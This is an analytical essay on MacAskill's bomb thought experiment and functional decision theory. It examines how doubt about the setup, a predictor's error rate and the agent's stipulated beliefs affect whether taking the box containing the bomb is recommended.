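There is a good case against being too suspicious of extreme numbers. *Strong Evidence Is Common* gives the example of its author, Mark Xu, telling someone his name. Before he spoke, the odds that a stranger was called Mark Xu were at best one to a million. Afterwards, the listener would probably have bet at 20 to 1 that this was the name on his driver's license. Those two words were therefore evidence with a strength of 20 million to 1.

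Ordinary observation can easily overcome even a prior probability of 10^-24. If someone tosses a coin 80 times and writes down the results, the chance of getting that exact sequence was 1 in 2^80, slightly less than the chance that MacAskill's predictor errs. That improbability is no reason to conclude that they misread the coin.

The coin and the bomb differ in whether some other explanation would make the result much more likely. Before the coin was tossed, no plausible kind of trickery made that particular sequence of heads and tails more likely. If it had landed heads 80 times in a row, a two-headed coin would have been an obvious explanation. MacAskill himself, writing on another subject, drew the same distinction between claims that are merely unlikely and claims that are "fishy". Any order of a shuffled deck is extremely improbable, but finding the cards sorted by suit and number is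 reason to suspect that nobody shuffled them. A bomb in front of a Left-taker is fishy because an incompetent predictor or a hoax would explain it much better than bad luck.

Strong evidence often makes a nearly impossible claim likely, but it rarely makes a likely claim certain to one part in a trillion trillion. Xu's listener ended up at 20 to 1, since Xu might have been joking or might have had a different name on the license. So seeing the bomb can easily persuade the agent that Left contains one, however unlikely that was beforehand. It is much harder for the agent to become sure enough of the predictor's accuracy to prefer bad luck as the explanation. *Weak Evidence is Common*, a reply to Xu, adds that strong evidence is common mainly where sources are mostly honest, as people are about their own names. Someone who leaves bombs in boxes may not be honest about the setup.

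A commenter on Xu's essay argued that someone who has trillion-to-one evidence for a claim and then finds trillion-to-one evidence against it should not let the two cancel out. Such a conflict should practically never arise, so at least one piece of evidence is almost certainly wrong or misunderstood. An agent determined to take Left faces this conflict when it sees a bomb there, because by the story's terms, the odds are a trillion trillion to one that Left is empty.

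An agent would also be wrong to trust the predictor so much that seeing a bomb could never count against her. Yudkowsky makes fun of this stubbornness in *Pascal's Muggle*. A stranger claims to be running the world as a computer simulation and offers to save a googolplex of lives (10 to the power of 10^100) for $5. The other character replies that the chance of being able to help so many people is about one in a googolplex. The stranger tears open the sky to prove his powers, but the character still won't believe that the lives are at stake, because no experience could outweigh such a small probability. It would always be more likely that the character's neurons had rearranged themselves at random and produced a false experience.

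An error rate of 10^-24 is far too large to cause this problem. Overcoming odds that low takes about 80 bits of evidence, as much as 80 coin tosses supply, and Yudkowsky estimates that a person's vision delivers about a million bits per second even after the brain's early processing. An agent can therefore come to believe that the predictor made an error, but it would need more evidence than the sight of the bomb, since a hoax would look the same.

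### Looking for signs of a fault

The Left-taker in the example faces odds of 5 × 10^14 to 1 against the story. To overcome them, it would need evidence at least that many times more likely if the predictor had erred than if the story were false. It might find a log of a cosmic ray striking the predictor's computer at the crucial moment. But whoever made up the predictor could also have made up the log, so the log might be only 1,000 times more likely if the error was genuine. Five independent clues of that strength would make a genuine error the better explanation, by about 2 to 1.

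Soares said that in real life an agent in front of the bomb should "spare no expense" in searching for signs that the predictor had malfunctioned before choosing. If the predictor had malfunctioned, he thought, the signs would almost certainly exist, and the agent could find them and avoid the bomb. MacAskill's case leaves room for a search, since the predictor is long dead and the agent has no deadline. Soares thought that an agent who lived this carefully should never be killed by such a bomb. But if he found no sign of a fault, he would still take Left, knowing that the bomb would kill him.

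## Does doubt about the setup change what functional decision theory recommends?

Whether FDT supports Soares's choice of Left depends on how much the agent doubted the story before it looked in the boxes. At MacAskill's error rate, this doubt matters far more than the predictor's mistakes, and a small doubt is enough to make Right the better policy.

### Adding doubt to the comparison

As before, q is the setup doubt and b is the chance of finding a bomb if the story is false. A Left-taker dies if the story is false and there happens to be a bomb, or if the story is true and the predictor errs. Its expected cost is

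(qb + (1 − q)ε) × D.

A Right-taker pays $100 if the story is false and there happens to be a bomb, or if the story is true and the predictor is right. Its expected cost is

(qb + (1 − q)(1 − ε)) × 100.

With q at zero, these are the costs from the earlier calculation without doubt. With ε so small that it makes no difference, the two costs are equal when

q = 100 / (bD + 100(1 − b)).

If b is 1/2 and death counts as a $1 million loss, FDT's recommendation changes when the doubt reaches about 1 in 5,000. If death counts as a $10 million loss, it changes at about 1 in 50,000. The table uses the $10 million figure and MacAskill's error rate.

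| Setup doubt (q) | Left-taker's expected cost | Right-taker's expected cost | FDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | Half a cent | $100 | Left |
| 1 in a million | $5 | $100 | Left |
| 1 in 50,000 | About $100 | About $100 | Either |
| 1 in 1,000 | $5,000 | $99.95 | Right |
| 1 in 100 | $50,000 | $99.50 | Right |
| 1 in 10 | $500,000 | $95 | Right |

The predictor's own errors add only $10^-17 to the cost of taking Left in each row. Even with a doubt of one in a billion, a much worse predictor who erred once in 10 billion predictions would add only a tenth of a cent.

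For a realistic agent, then, the predictor's error rate of 10^-24 hardly matters. Soares's imagined agent was only 90% confident in the setup. Not all of the remaining 10% is doubt of the relevant kind, but if even a thousandth of it is, q is 1 in 10,000. At that q, FDT recommends Right to an agent that values its life at $10 million, and making the predictor more accurate wouldn't change the recommendation.

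The agent also has to estimate b. If someone who stages a false story always includes a bomb, b is 1 and the threshold for q falls to 1 in 100,000. If only one false story in a thousand includes a bomb, the threshold is almost 1%. The formula also assumes that every bomb is live. If half the bombs in false stories were fakes, the threshold would roughly double.

A mistake about the predictor's rule needs separate treatment because the bomb would still depend on the agent's choice. Let m be the probability that the agent has the rule backwards. The policies break even when m is 100 / (D + 100), so m works like an error rate. An agent that values its life at $10 million and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of having the rule backwards should take Right.

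### Why so little doubt is enough

FDT's recommendation in Newcomb's problem holds under far more doubt than its recommendation in the bomb case. If the predictor's forecast is perfect and depends on the agent's choice, one-boxing is better by $999,000. If the forecast doesn't depend on the choice, two-boxing is better by $1,000. An FDT agent should therefore take one box as long as it thinks there is more than a 0.1% chance that the forecast depends on its choice. In the bomb case, an agent that values its life at $10 million has to be about 99.998% sure of this before it takes Left.

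A discussion prompted by *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a 2026 defense of FDT, considers two problems with very unequal stakes. One is a small Newcomb's problem with prizes of $1 and $1,000. In the other, called Bloody Revenge, an agent receives $1 billion if it would have taken both boxes in the small problem. FDT recommends taking one box when the small problem stands alone. But if an agent that seems to be facing the small problem might be a simulation that decides the payout in Bloody Revenge, FDT can recommend taking both. With these prizes, a probability of about one in a million is enough. The discussion concludes that FDT gives a definite answer only after someone has specified which problems are possible and how much weight each one gets.

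The same post argues that such suspicions usually cancel out, because for every deception that punishes a theory there is an opposite one that rewards it. That doesn't work in the bomb case. Balancing a hoaxer who leaves a live bomb would require an equally likely deception in which the agent gains something worth $10 million by taking a box with a bomb in it, and nothing in the scenario suggests one.

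### Dying for a link that probably doesn't exist

Suppose that, before looking, the agent thinks there is only a one-in-a-billion chance that the story is false. By the table, FDT recommends Left by a wide margin. But if an agent committed to taking Left then sees a bomb there, it should be almost certain that the story is false. It no longer believes that anyone's forecast depended on its choice, yet FDT still recommends taking Left.

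In an imagined set of 2 billion games, the story is false in two, and one of those two has a bomb. If Left-takers play all the games, one of them dies, which counts as a loss of $10 million. If Right-takers play them, they pay about $200 billion in total. A Left-taker that sees a bomb learns that it is in the fatal game, but the Left-takers' total already includes that death, and FDT gives the game no more weight than before.

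In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, Bentham's Bulldog objects that a decision theory should specify what it is rational to do at the time of acting, and that burning brings no benefit at that time. Doubt about the setup seems to strengthen this objection. In MacAskill's version, the defender can at least say that the link was real and the agent was unlucky. Here the agent thinks there was probably never any link.

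MacAskill raised a similar worry in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, using a choice of sandwich as the example. Someone used to think they preferred avocado to hummus, but has tasted both and found they prefer hummus. MacAskill argued that FDT will recommend avocado if it uses the probabilities from before the tasting. Demski replied that a policy can give a different response to each thing the agent might learn. "Eat whichever I turn out to like" scores better by those earlier probabilities than "eat avocado whatever happens", so FDT recommends hummus.

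Demski's answer works for sandwiches because nobody is predicting what the agent would do if it discovered that it likes hummus. In the bomb case, the agent would like to take Left on seeing a bomb if the story is true and Right if it is false, but it can't do both because the two situations look the same to it.

The agent's conviction that the story is false doesn't help it tell the two cases apart either. If the story is true, a good model of the agent will predict that seeing a bomb produces the same conviction. If the model also predicts that this conviction makes the agent take Right, the predictor forecasts Right and puts a bomb in Left. So an agent whose policy is "take Left, unless the bomb convinces me that the story is false" takes Right and pays $100 in nearly every game where the story is true.

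This is a good reply, but it doesn't remove the whole difficulty. In Vaniver's coin bet, the person who pays after losing knows that the coin could have landed the other way and that the predictor would then have rewarded them. In the bomb case, if there was never a predictor, being a Left-taker could never have kept the bomb out of the box, even though the agent once thought it might. Someone could consistently pay the lost bet and still refuse to die for a belief they have since given up. The doubt therefore makes the objection somewhat stronger, although a defender who judges every policy by the earlier odds will treat the two cases alike.

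Real agents have larger doubts about the setup, but whether those doubts would lead FDT to recommend Right depends on how bad the loss is, so a defender can't always avoid the problem by appealing to them. In the version with a $1,000 bill and a predictor who errs 1% of the time, FDT recommends Left until the setup doubt reaches about one in six, taking b as 1/2. If the doubt is 10%, a Left-taker expects to lose $59 and a Right-taker about $94. A Left-taker that finds a bill should think it about 85% likely that the story is false, but FDT still recommends taking the bill.

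### What if the agent updates first?

FDT doesn't tell agents to assume that a prediction depends on their decision when it doesn't. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, by Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein, gives the example of a predictor who goes only by eye color. Even if 99% of blue-eyed people take two boxes, a blue-eyed FDT agent has no influence on the prediction and should take both boxes. One defender of FDT in the discussion of *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* wrote that an FDT agent would not take Left unless it believed that someone had modeled its decision procedure.

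Perhaps the agent should revise its beliefs about the link when it sees the bomb, before applying FDT. One commenter on MacAskill's essay thought it more likely that the agent was misinformed about the predictor, and favored Right.

But this procedure leads to the loop described earlier, in which the agent favors Right whenever it expects to take Left, and Left whenever it expects to take Right.

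Whether the agent prefers Left depends on how sure it is that it will take Left. Suppose its initial doubt is one in a billion, b is 1/2 and D is $10 million. After seeing the bomb, it reckons that Left is fatal if the story is false and almost perfectly safe if the story is true, so it prefers Left as long as its revised doubt is below 1 in 100,000. By the earlier formula for the revised doubt, this requires the agent to think it has more than about a 1 in 20,000 chance of taking Right. If it is surer than that of taking Left, it prefers Right.

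CDT has a similar difficulty in Death in Damascus, a problem that goes back to the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper. In Soares and Levinstein's version, Death tells you he is coming for you tomorrow. You can stay in Damascus or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo, and you will die if you and Death are in the same city. Death has already decided where to go by predicting your choice perfectly. You value your life at $1,000.

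If you are 90% sure that you will stay, you should think that Death is probably in Damascus. On CDT, staying is then worth $100 and fleeing $899. But once fleeing looks better, you become more confident that you will flee, so Death is more likely to be in Aleppo and staying looks better again. The philosopher James Joyce proposes that you keep revising your beliefs until the two options look equally good, which happens when you are 50.05% sure of staying. His version of CDT then permits either choice. You die whichever you choose, and if you flee you also pay $1.

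An FDT agent avoids this loop. It assumes that Death will be in whichever city its decision procedure selects, so it expects to die either way and stays in Damascus to save the dollar.

The agent that updates first in the bomb case has a balance point like Joyce's, at about 99.995% confidence that it will take Left. But its loop has a different source. The agent uses the bomb as evidence that the story is false, but when it considers what happens if the story is true, it ignores having seen the bomb and imagines that Left would be empty if it took Left.

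The loop comes from using one method to assess the story and another to assess the boxes, and using the same method for both removes it. An agent that treats the bomb as a fact throughout takes Right, because Left is fatal whether or not the story is true. An agent that compares policies using the odds it held before looking keeps its doubt at one in a billion, whatever it expects to do, and takes Left.

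The same mixture may explain a claim JBlack made in the discussion of MacAskill's original wording. JBlack considered a probability p that the predictor simulated the agent without a note and wrote the note afterwards, in which case the agent's response to the note had no influence on the forecast. JBlack thought FDT would recommend Right unless p was microscopic, and gave one in a million as an example of a chance large enough to matter. This makes sense if the agent takes the bomb as given when the response and the forecast aren't linked. But if the simulated agent saw no note and an empty Left, and so took Left, the predictor would have left the box empty unless she erred. Then b would be about 10^-24, and this particular doubt would add almost nothing to a Left-taker's expected cost. Before looking, taking Left would be the better policy unless p is extremely close to 1. JBlack later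 set this argument aside for other reasons.

The loop still reflects a real puzzle about which observations an FDT agent should update on. The agent must update on some of them to learn about the predictor. A natural rule is to update on anything it would have observed under any policy. It can then use what it read about the predictor yesterday, but not a bomb whose presence depends on its policy. But the agent doubts whether the bomb's presence depends on its policy, and the bomb is some of its best evidence on that question. Comparing policies in advance avoids the puzzle by fixing q before the agent looks.

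### Weighting each link by its probability

The pragmatic version of FDT proposed in 2026 includes doubt about the link in the decision. The agent first works out what CDT recommends and the expected value of following it. It then looks for parts of the world that seem to compute the same thing as its own decision procedure, such as a predictor's simulation. For each possible link, it finds the policy that would be best if the link were real and calculates that policy's expected value. With probability p, the world responds as the link implies. With probability 1 − p, the world does not depend on the agent's policy and behaves as CDT models it. The agent adopts the best policy it finds if that policy has a higher expected value than following CDT, and otherwise follows CDT.

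In the bomb case, CDT recommends Right, at a cost of $100. The possible link is between what the agent does on seeing a bomb and what the predictor forecast, and the best policy if this link is real is to take Left. If the agent takes the bomb as given when the link is unreal, Left costs about

(1 − p) × D.

Suppose the agent values its life at $10 million and, after checking the predictor's credentials, is 99.9% sure of the link. Taking Left then has an expected cost of $10,000, so the agent follows CDT and pays the $100. If it is 99.9999% sure, the expected cost is only $10, and it takes Left. It breaks even at 99.999%, the same threshold as in the combined formula with b set to 1.

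This procedure improves on a bare statement of FDT by giving a definite fallback to an agent that can't establish a link. But the weighting doesn't specify when the agent should assess p. Before looking, a committed Left-taker might put the chance that there is no link at one in a billion, which makes the expected cost of Left one cent. After seeing the bomb, it should put the chance of a real link at about 2 × 10^-15, which makes the expected cost of Left nearly the full $10 million. Under the proposal, a death in the bomb case is an accepted consequence of a good policy, so p is evidently meant to be assessed before looking.

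The pragmatic version also requires that the agent can carry out the policy. For example, a traveler in the desert may be unable to fake trustworthiness but able to become genuinely grateful and willing to pay. Many people could not make themselves burn to death for $100, however strong the argument for being a Left-taker. They can't exploit the link even if it is real, so on this version they should take Right.

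Bentham's Bulldog would object to p. They argue that unless the predictor runs an exact simulation, there is no fact about whether her procedure would have given a different output if the agent's procedure had. If so, p is not the probability of anything. One reply is the pragmatic version, on which a link counts if the agent can find, test and use it by ordinary methods. That makes p easier to interpret.

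### Does the evidence in the story support Left?

JBlack concludes that FDT recommends Right on the evidence MacAskill provides. Doubt about the predictor's accuracy with Left-takers is enough to reach this conclusion, even for someone who is sure the predictor exists.

This kind of doubt has almost the same effect as doubting that there is any predictor. Let t be the chance that the predictor guesses about Left-takers by tossing a coin, and suppose that she is otherwise accurate. Her average error rate for Left-takers is then t/2. If death counts as a $10 million loss, FDT recommends Right when t is above about 1 in 50,000, the same threshold as for q when b is 1/2.

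JBlack also assumed that the agent's death would be enormously bad. Because the agent is the last person in the universe, JBlack compared the $100 with burning to death "all intelligent life in the universe". If that were a billion times as bad as a $10 million loss, D would be $10^16 and the threshold for t would fall to about 1 in 50 trillion. An agent with a one-in-a-billion doubt should then take Right, whereas it should take Left if D is $10 million.

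JBlack's other assumption, that the stated error rate may describe quite different agents, doesn't hold in the Bomb* version in *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*. But an agent that only has good evidence for the rate given there must still allow for the chance that the evidence is misleading, and a chance of 1 in 1,000 is more than enough to make Right the better policy at $10 million. If the agent is certain of the rate, q and t are both zero, and FDT recommends Left.

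## May the agent reject the description of the case?

In his main reply to MacAskill, Soares denies that the case, as told, can happen to an agent like him. This differs from doubting the story, where the agent accepts that there is a bomb in front of it and asks how it got there. When MacAskill says that there is a bomb in Left, Soares answers that he sees no bomb and loses nothing, while an agent that would pay sees one and loses $100. He could be wrong about this only once in a trillion trillion times, and he says he has confidently denied many things that were far more probable.

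This reply depends on trusting the predictor. The more accurate she is, the surer an agent that takes Left can be that it will never see a bomb. An agent that suspects she is a fraud has less reason to deny that the bomb is there, so a defender of Left can't simply combine the two responses.

### With a perfect predictor

Suppose first that the predictor cannot err. In the repaired case, these three statements can't all be true:

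- The predictor correctly forecast what the agent does on seeing a bomb in Left.
- She forecast Right, and so put a bomb in Left.
- The agent takes Left.

Soares compares the bomb case to a question about two banknotes. Someone tells you to assume you will take a $5 bill, then asks whether you will take it or a $10 bill, with a $100 fine for violating the laws of logic. You can refuse the assumption, because which bill you take is up to you. With a perfect predictor, "there is a bomb in Left" is the same kind of assumption, since it implies that you will take Right.

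This step is valid. It also explains the title of *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), a dialogue from MIRI, the research institute where Soares and Yudkowsky worked. In it, Soares answers an acquaintance's questions about *Cheating Death in Damascus*. If the predictor is perfect, a Left-taker's way of deciding ensures that the scene with the bomb can't happen, whereas people usually think of a decision as picking the best of several outcomes that could all happen.

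The commenter who invented SpiteBot concluded from this that if you resolve to defy the forecast in any situation you would hate to be in, no perfect predictor will put you there. You will encounter such situations only as hypothetical cases described by philosophers.

An example from another online discussion makes this kind of choice seem less strange. A perfect predictor cooks you dinner and serves only dishes she predicts you will eat. If she serves something you dislike, you know you will eat it, since otherwise she wouldn't have served it. You should still be someone who refuses such dishes, because then she will have to cook something else.

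Heighn held that Left is the correct decision, but also that anyone who found themselves looking at the bomb would take Right, because the predictor's model of them had already taken Right and the two must choose alike, just as two calculators must give the same answer to 2 + 2. Achmiz replied that in that case they agreed on the only question MacAskill had asked. Both of Heighn's claims are true if the predictor is perfect. Taking Left is the cheaper policy, and everyone who sees a bomb takes Right. But if she can err, an agent whose policy is to take Left may still face a bomb and need to know what to do.

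### With a predictor who sometimes errs

MacAskill's predictor sometimes errs, and Achmiz argued that this removes the contradiction. If the scene would be impossible with a perfect predictor, then the fact that it occurs proves that the predictor isn't perfect.

Soares again splits the case into games where the predictor is stumped and games where she is accurate. Only in the accurate games does an agent that takes Left contradict the claim that there was a bomb. He thinks the agent may still reject the description if it includes some uncertainty. If someone says there is a 99% chance that you are in a certain game, and you can refute that by what you do, you may tell them that they are 99% wrong. So his answer depends on exactly what he is told.

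| What the agent is told | Soares's response |
|---|---|
| The predictor is perfect, and there is a bomb in Left | There is no bomb |
| The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion times, and there is a bomb in Left | There is no bomb, with one exception in a trillion trillion |
| The predictor has malfunctioned, and there is a bomb in Left | He takes Right |
| The predictor may have malfunctioned, and if she hasn't, the bomb depends on what the agent would do | He accepts the description |

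The dispute is about the second row. A Left-taker that plays a trillion trillion games and announces in each that there is no bomb will be wrong about once. But MacAskill asks only about games with a bomb, and in those the announcement is always false. Soares's figure is correct as a frequency over all games, but it doesn't apply to an agent that has seen the bomb.

Soares doesn't deny that the bomb is in the box, since he says that an agent in that position should take Left knowing that the bomb will kill it. He objects that MacAskill states as a fixed fact something that depends on the agent. Other defenders were less careful. One of them, assuming a perfect predictor for simplicity, wrote that an agent that takes the box with the bomb will find that it has always been empty. Achmiz kept asking what would physically happen, and with a fallible predictor the answer is that the bomb goes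 off.

Soares also argued that an agent shouldn't treat a chance of one in a trillion trillion very differently from a logical impossibility, partly because people are rarely that sure of their logic. If he is right, the answer for a perfect predictor should also hold for an almost perfect one.

Soares's argument requires the cost of taking Left to shrink smoothly to zero as the predictor's error rate falls. The expected cost before looking does shrink this way. If death counts as a $10 million loss, it is $10 when the predictor errs once in a million times, $10^-17 at MacAskill's rate, and zero when she is perfect. But the cost of taking Left *after seeing a bomb* is $10 million at every error rate above zero. Soares's argument therefore works for someone who already accepts that the expected cost before looking is the one that matters, which Achmiz does not.

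Being able to refute the description also doesn't show that the agent should take Left. That still depends on the odds and the stakes. Suppose the predictor errs once in 1,000 times. A Left-taker could still tell MacAskill that he was 99.9% wrong about the bomb, but its expected cost would be $10,000, compared with $99.90 for a Right-taker, so FDT recommends Right.

Soares joked that if the predictor is accurate and he takes a bomb he can see, he gets a puppy, because anything follows from a contradiction. His point was that we can reach nonsense if we work out the consequences of an act while assuming something the act would make false.

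MacAskill makes a similar complaint about FDT in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He tries to imagine that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. If it isn't, either mathematics is radically different or every statement is true, and he ends up imagining worlds with no atoms and nothing of value. An FDT agent has to imagine its procedure giving an output that it doesn't give, without changing everything else so drastically. In the bomb case, the predictor's rule specifies what to imagine: if she forecasts Left, the box is empty.

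Soares conceded that no argument would persuade a follower of CDT to imagine alternatives the way a follower of FDT does, or the reverse. He thinks people have both intuitions and must find some other way to choose between them.

### Is the described situation real?

Vladimir Nesov, another defender of Left, attributed the disagreement to how people read the case. In the discussion of *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, Nesov wrote that most readers naturally assume the described situation is real. Nesov did not assume this. A policy specifies a response to every situation, including those that will never occur because of the policy itself, and a predictor can examine those responses too.

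Nesov's example was a computer program that takes any text as input and returns 0 or 1. Nesov argued that even if nobody ever runs it on the text "green sky", there is a fact about what it would return, say 0, and someone could prove things about that answer without running the program. Achmiz disagreed, saying that a function nobody calls returns nothing. Achmiz also held that whatever happens to an agent is real by definition, and so would behave as though the sky had turned green if it did.

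Nesov is right about the program. A calculator that nobody has used to add 6288 and 1048 is still built so that it would show 7336 if someone did, and a predictor relies on facts like this. It also makes sense to ask what a Left-taker would do on seeing a bomb, even if it never sees one.

But this doesn't give an agent looking at a bomb a reason to think the bomb isn't there. Nesov used "impossible" to cover events that do happen but with extremely low probability, such as making a billion dollars on the stock market by following a random number generator. Achmiz objected that the word doesn't normally mean this. The objection matters here because calling the scene impossible obscures the one game MacAskill is asking about.

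Another commenter, writing about perfect predictors, put the point more clearly. People can't make their current situation inconsistent, because they are already in it, but they can write a program that can never end up in the situation a given input describes, because its response to that input would contradict the description. This version keeps what is right in Soares's argument without suggesting that an agent can make a bomb disappear.

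Nesov also put the view in terms of probability, treating the scene with the bomb as one part of a space of possible outcomes. He argued that calling that part "actual" doesn't change the agent's goal, which is to do as well as possible over the whole space. Achmiz replied that once one outcome has occurred, the agent can do nothing about the others, so that goal no longer has any point. This exchange gets closer to the real disagreement than the question of whether the bomb is real, because both sides can agree that the bomb is there.

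Achmiz also advised, more generally, that an agent facing a situation it had thought logically impossible should reconsider what is possible. That is sensible, but the agent should be careful about which belief it gives up. An agent that believes the predictor is perfect, believes that it is a Left-taker and then sees a bomb must be wrong about something. Until it has chosen, though, its only mistake may be believing that it is a Left-taker.

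### How would anyone get into this situation?

Demski had a different reason for not taking the description at face value. MacAskill describes the problem as it looks after the agent has seen the bomb, but he also gives a failure rate, which implies that things could have gone differently. So Demski asked for a "construction", or a way of putting agents into the problem, and wanted to judge agents by how well they do when put into it that way.

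Demski worried that rejecting the description of a case might sound like an unprincipled refusal to answer. But sometimes a case can't be constructed for agents who follow a particular theory, and Demski thought this can count in the theory's favor, since those agents never get into that situation. The smoking lesion problem may be an example, because the statistics it assumes about who smokes and who has the lesion might be impossible in a population that followed EDT. For a fallible predictor, another commenter suggested changing the motto of MIRI's dialogue to say that decisions are for making bad outcomes *unlikely*. This fits the bomb case better, since an agent who takes Left makes the bomb extremely improbable but can't rule it out.

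In the repaired bomb case, the construction is the predictor's own procedure. If she applies it to Left-takers, about one in a trillion trillion of them will see a bomb.

Someone who wanted to make Left-takers face a bomb more reliably would have to use another method, such as putting a bomb in Left every time, whatever the forecast, or making the predictor repeat her forecast until it came out as Right. Every Left-taker would then die, while every Right-taker would pay $100 and live, so FDT would recommend Right. FDT recommends Left only when the method hardly ever puts a Left-taker in front of a bomb. A reader who imagines the bomb as if it had been put there by stipulation may be imagining a case in which FDT also recommends Right.

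The construction shows which problem FDT addresses, but it doesn't show that the description is illegitimate. MacAskill's predictor will occasionally put a bomb in front of someone who takes Left, and a decision theory should cover that agent's choice. Demski accepts this and thinks the agent should take Left.

Critics can also accept the construction without accepting Demski's way of judging agents. MacAskill prefers what he calls global causal decision theory, which applies CDT separately to acts, characters, rules and anything else one might evaluate. On this view, cooperating can be the wrong act in a prisoner's dilemma (a game in which each player does better by betraying the other), even though it is best to be the sort of person who cooperates. Similarly, it could be best to become a Left-taker before the predictor makes her forecast, but still irrational to take Left on seeing a bomb.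 MacAskill would then not dispute the claim that Left-takers do better on average.

Demski thinks the best policy should be made up of the best acts. In game theory, the equivalent question is whether a good strategy has to be the best one from every point in the game onward, including points it almost never reaches. CDT requires this, but FDT doesn't. Asking for a construction doesn't settle which is right.

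### What may a thought experiment stipulate?

When Heighn kept bringing up the games without a bomb, Achmiz said that anyone who was "fighting the hypothetical" should say so, since otherwise the two of them were discussing different problems. Rejecting the terms of a thought experiment can be a way of avoiding an awkward question. Scott Alexander has recommended imagining the "least convenient possible world", in which one's preferred way out is unavailable. If a defender of FDT says that the predictor is probably a fraud, the critic can ask what the agent should do if she isn't.

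This is a fair question, and many defenders of Left answer it. Heighn agreed with Achmiz that the bomb case was a fair problem, because followers of every theory face it. Another commenter thought it was unfair to consider only such an unlikely event.

A thought experiment about what an agent should choose can stipulate the contents of the boxes, the costs and the agent's beliefs, however odd, but not the choice itself. With a perfect predictor, a bomb in Left fixes the agent's choice, so Soares may reject that version. MacAskill's own version leaves both choices possible, so he may ask what a Left-taker should do if it sees a bomb.

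The case also stipulates that the agent is certain what each box would do to it. MacAskill's first defense of certainty is that people are certain of whatever they count as evidence. This lets him stipulate an agent that is certain of the bomb, but it doesn't affect FDT's calculation. FDT uses the probability, assessed before the agent looks, that it would find a bomb if it were going to take Left. That probability is 10^-24 however certain the agent is after looking.

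MacAskill's other defense was that Guaranteed Payoffs could require only near-certainty. But an agent shouldn't always choose the act that does best in the situation they are nearly certain they are in. Someone who is 99.9999% sure that a gun is empty shouldn't fire it at their own head for $1. If they value their life at $10 million, the expected loss is $10. To rule out such choices, the principle has to take into account what is at stake in the unlikely situations too. It then amounts to choosing the act with the best expected value given what one now believes, which is the rule that FDT rejects. MacAskill can drop the requirement of certainty, but his principle then seems less obviously true, because it assumes one side of the dispute.

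Demski also argued that an agent certain of everything would be certain of what it was about to do, and so would have nothing to decide. Demski therefore thought that a case like the bomb needs either some uncertainty beforehand, which the failure rate provides, or a perfect predictor, which raises the problem of impossible choices. The agent can be certain of the bomb, but it must regard its own choice as open.

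The 2026 essay that introduced Bomb* accepts all the stipulations and still recommends Left, so one can defend Left without Soares's refusal. The essay treats FDT as a theory of commitment, on which an agent should do whatever it would have been good to commit to in advance. Its hero sees the bomb, wonders whether it is a prank, rules that out because the predictor doesn't lie, and eventually takes Left and burns. In a note, the essay adds that anyone who faced this in real life should rethink all their assumptions and seriously wonder whether they had gone mad. But it holds the hero's beliefs fixed because the case is hypothetical.

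It is legitimate to stipulate that the agent has no doubts about the setup, but doing so makes people's reactions to the case harder to interpret. A reader who imagines standing in front of the bomb may still have the doubts they would have in real life, even if told not to. With a realistic amount of doubt, FDT would usually recommend Right as well. Someone who is horrified by the advice to take Left could therefore be reacting to a situation in which FDT wouldn't give that advice.

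Readers have to accept much less in the version with the $1,000 bill, since FDT recommends Left there even with a 1% error rate and a 10% doubt about the story. If a reader still thinks that taking the bill is irrational, a defender of FDT can't plausibly blame that judgment on an unbelievable description.

### Can a committed Left-taker believe the whole story?

Suppose the agent is certain that it will take Left, that the predictor had a 10^-24 chance of being wrong about it, and that there is a bomb in Left. Together these beliefs imply that the predictor made a mistake, so they would contradict each other only if her error rate were zero. The beliefs that MacAskill's case requires of a Left-taker are therefore coherent.

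By the earlier Bayesian calculation, though, a Left-taker that sees a bomb should attribute it to a genuine prediction error only if its initial doubt about the story was below about two in a trillion trillion. An author can stipulate an agent with so little doubt, but it is hard to see how anyone could get enough evidence to justify that confidence.

The agent would need to be just as sure of itself. The hero of the Bomb* essay lunges for the right-hand box at the last moment and stops inches away. Someone who might do that is not certain to take Left, and if they trust the predictor, they should treat the bomb as a sign that they are about to take Right.

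Critics of FDT need fewer of these stipulations than its defenders do. Guaranteed Payoffs applies to any agent that is sure that Left will kill it and Right will cost it $100, whether or not anyone made a prediction. FDT's argument for Left also requires a reliable prediction that depended on what the agent would do. If a defender rejects that part of the description, the agent still faces the bomb but loses its reason to take Left.
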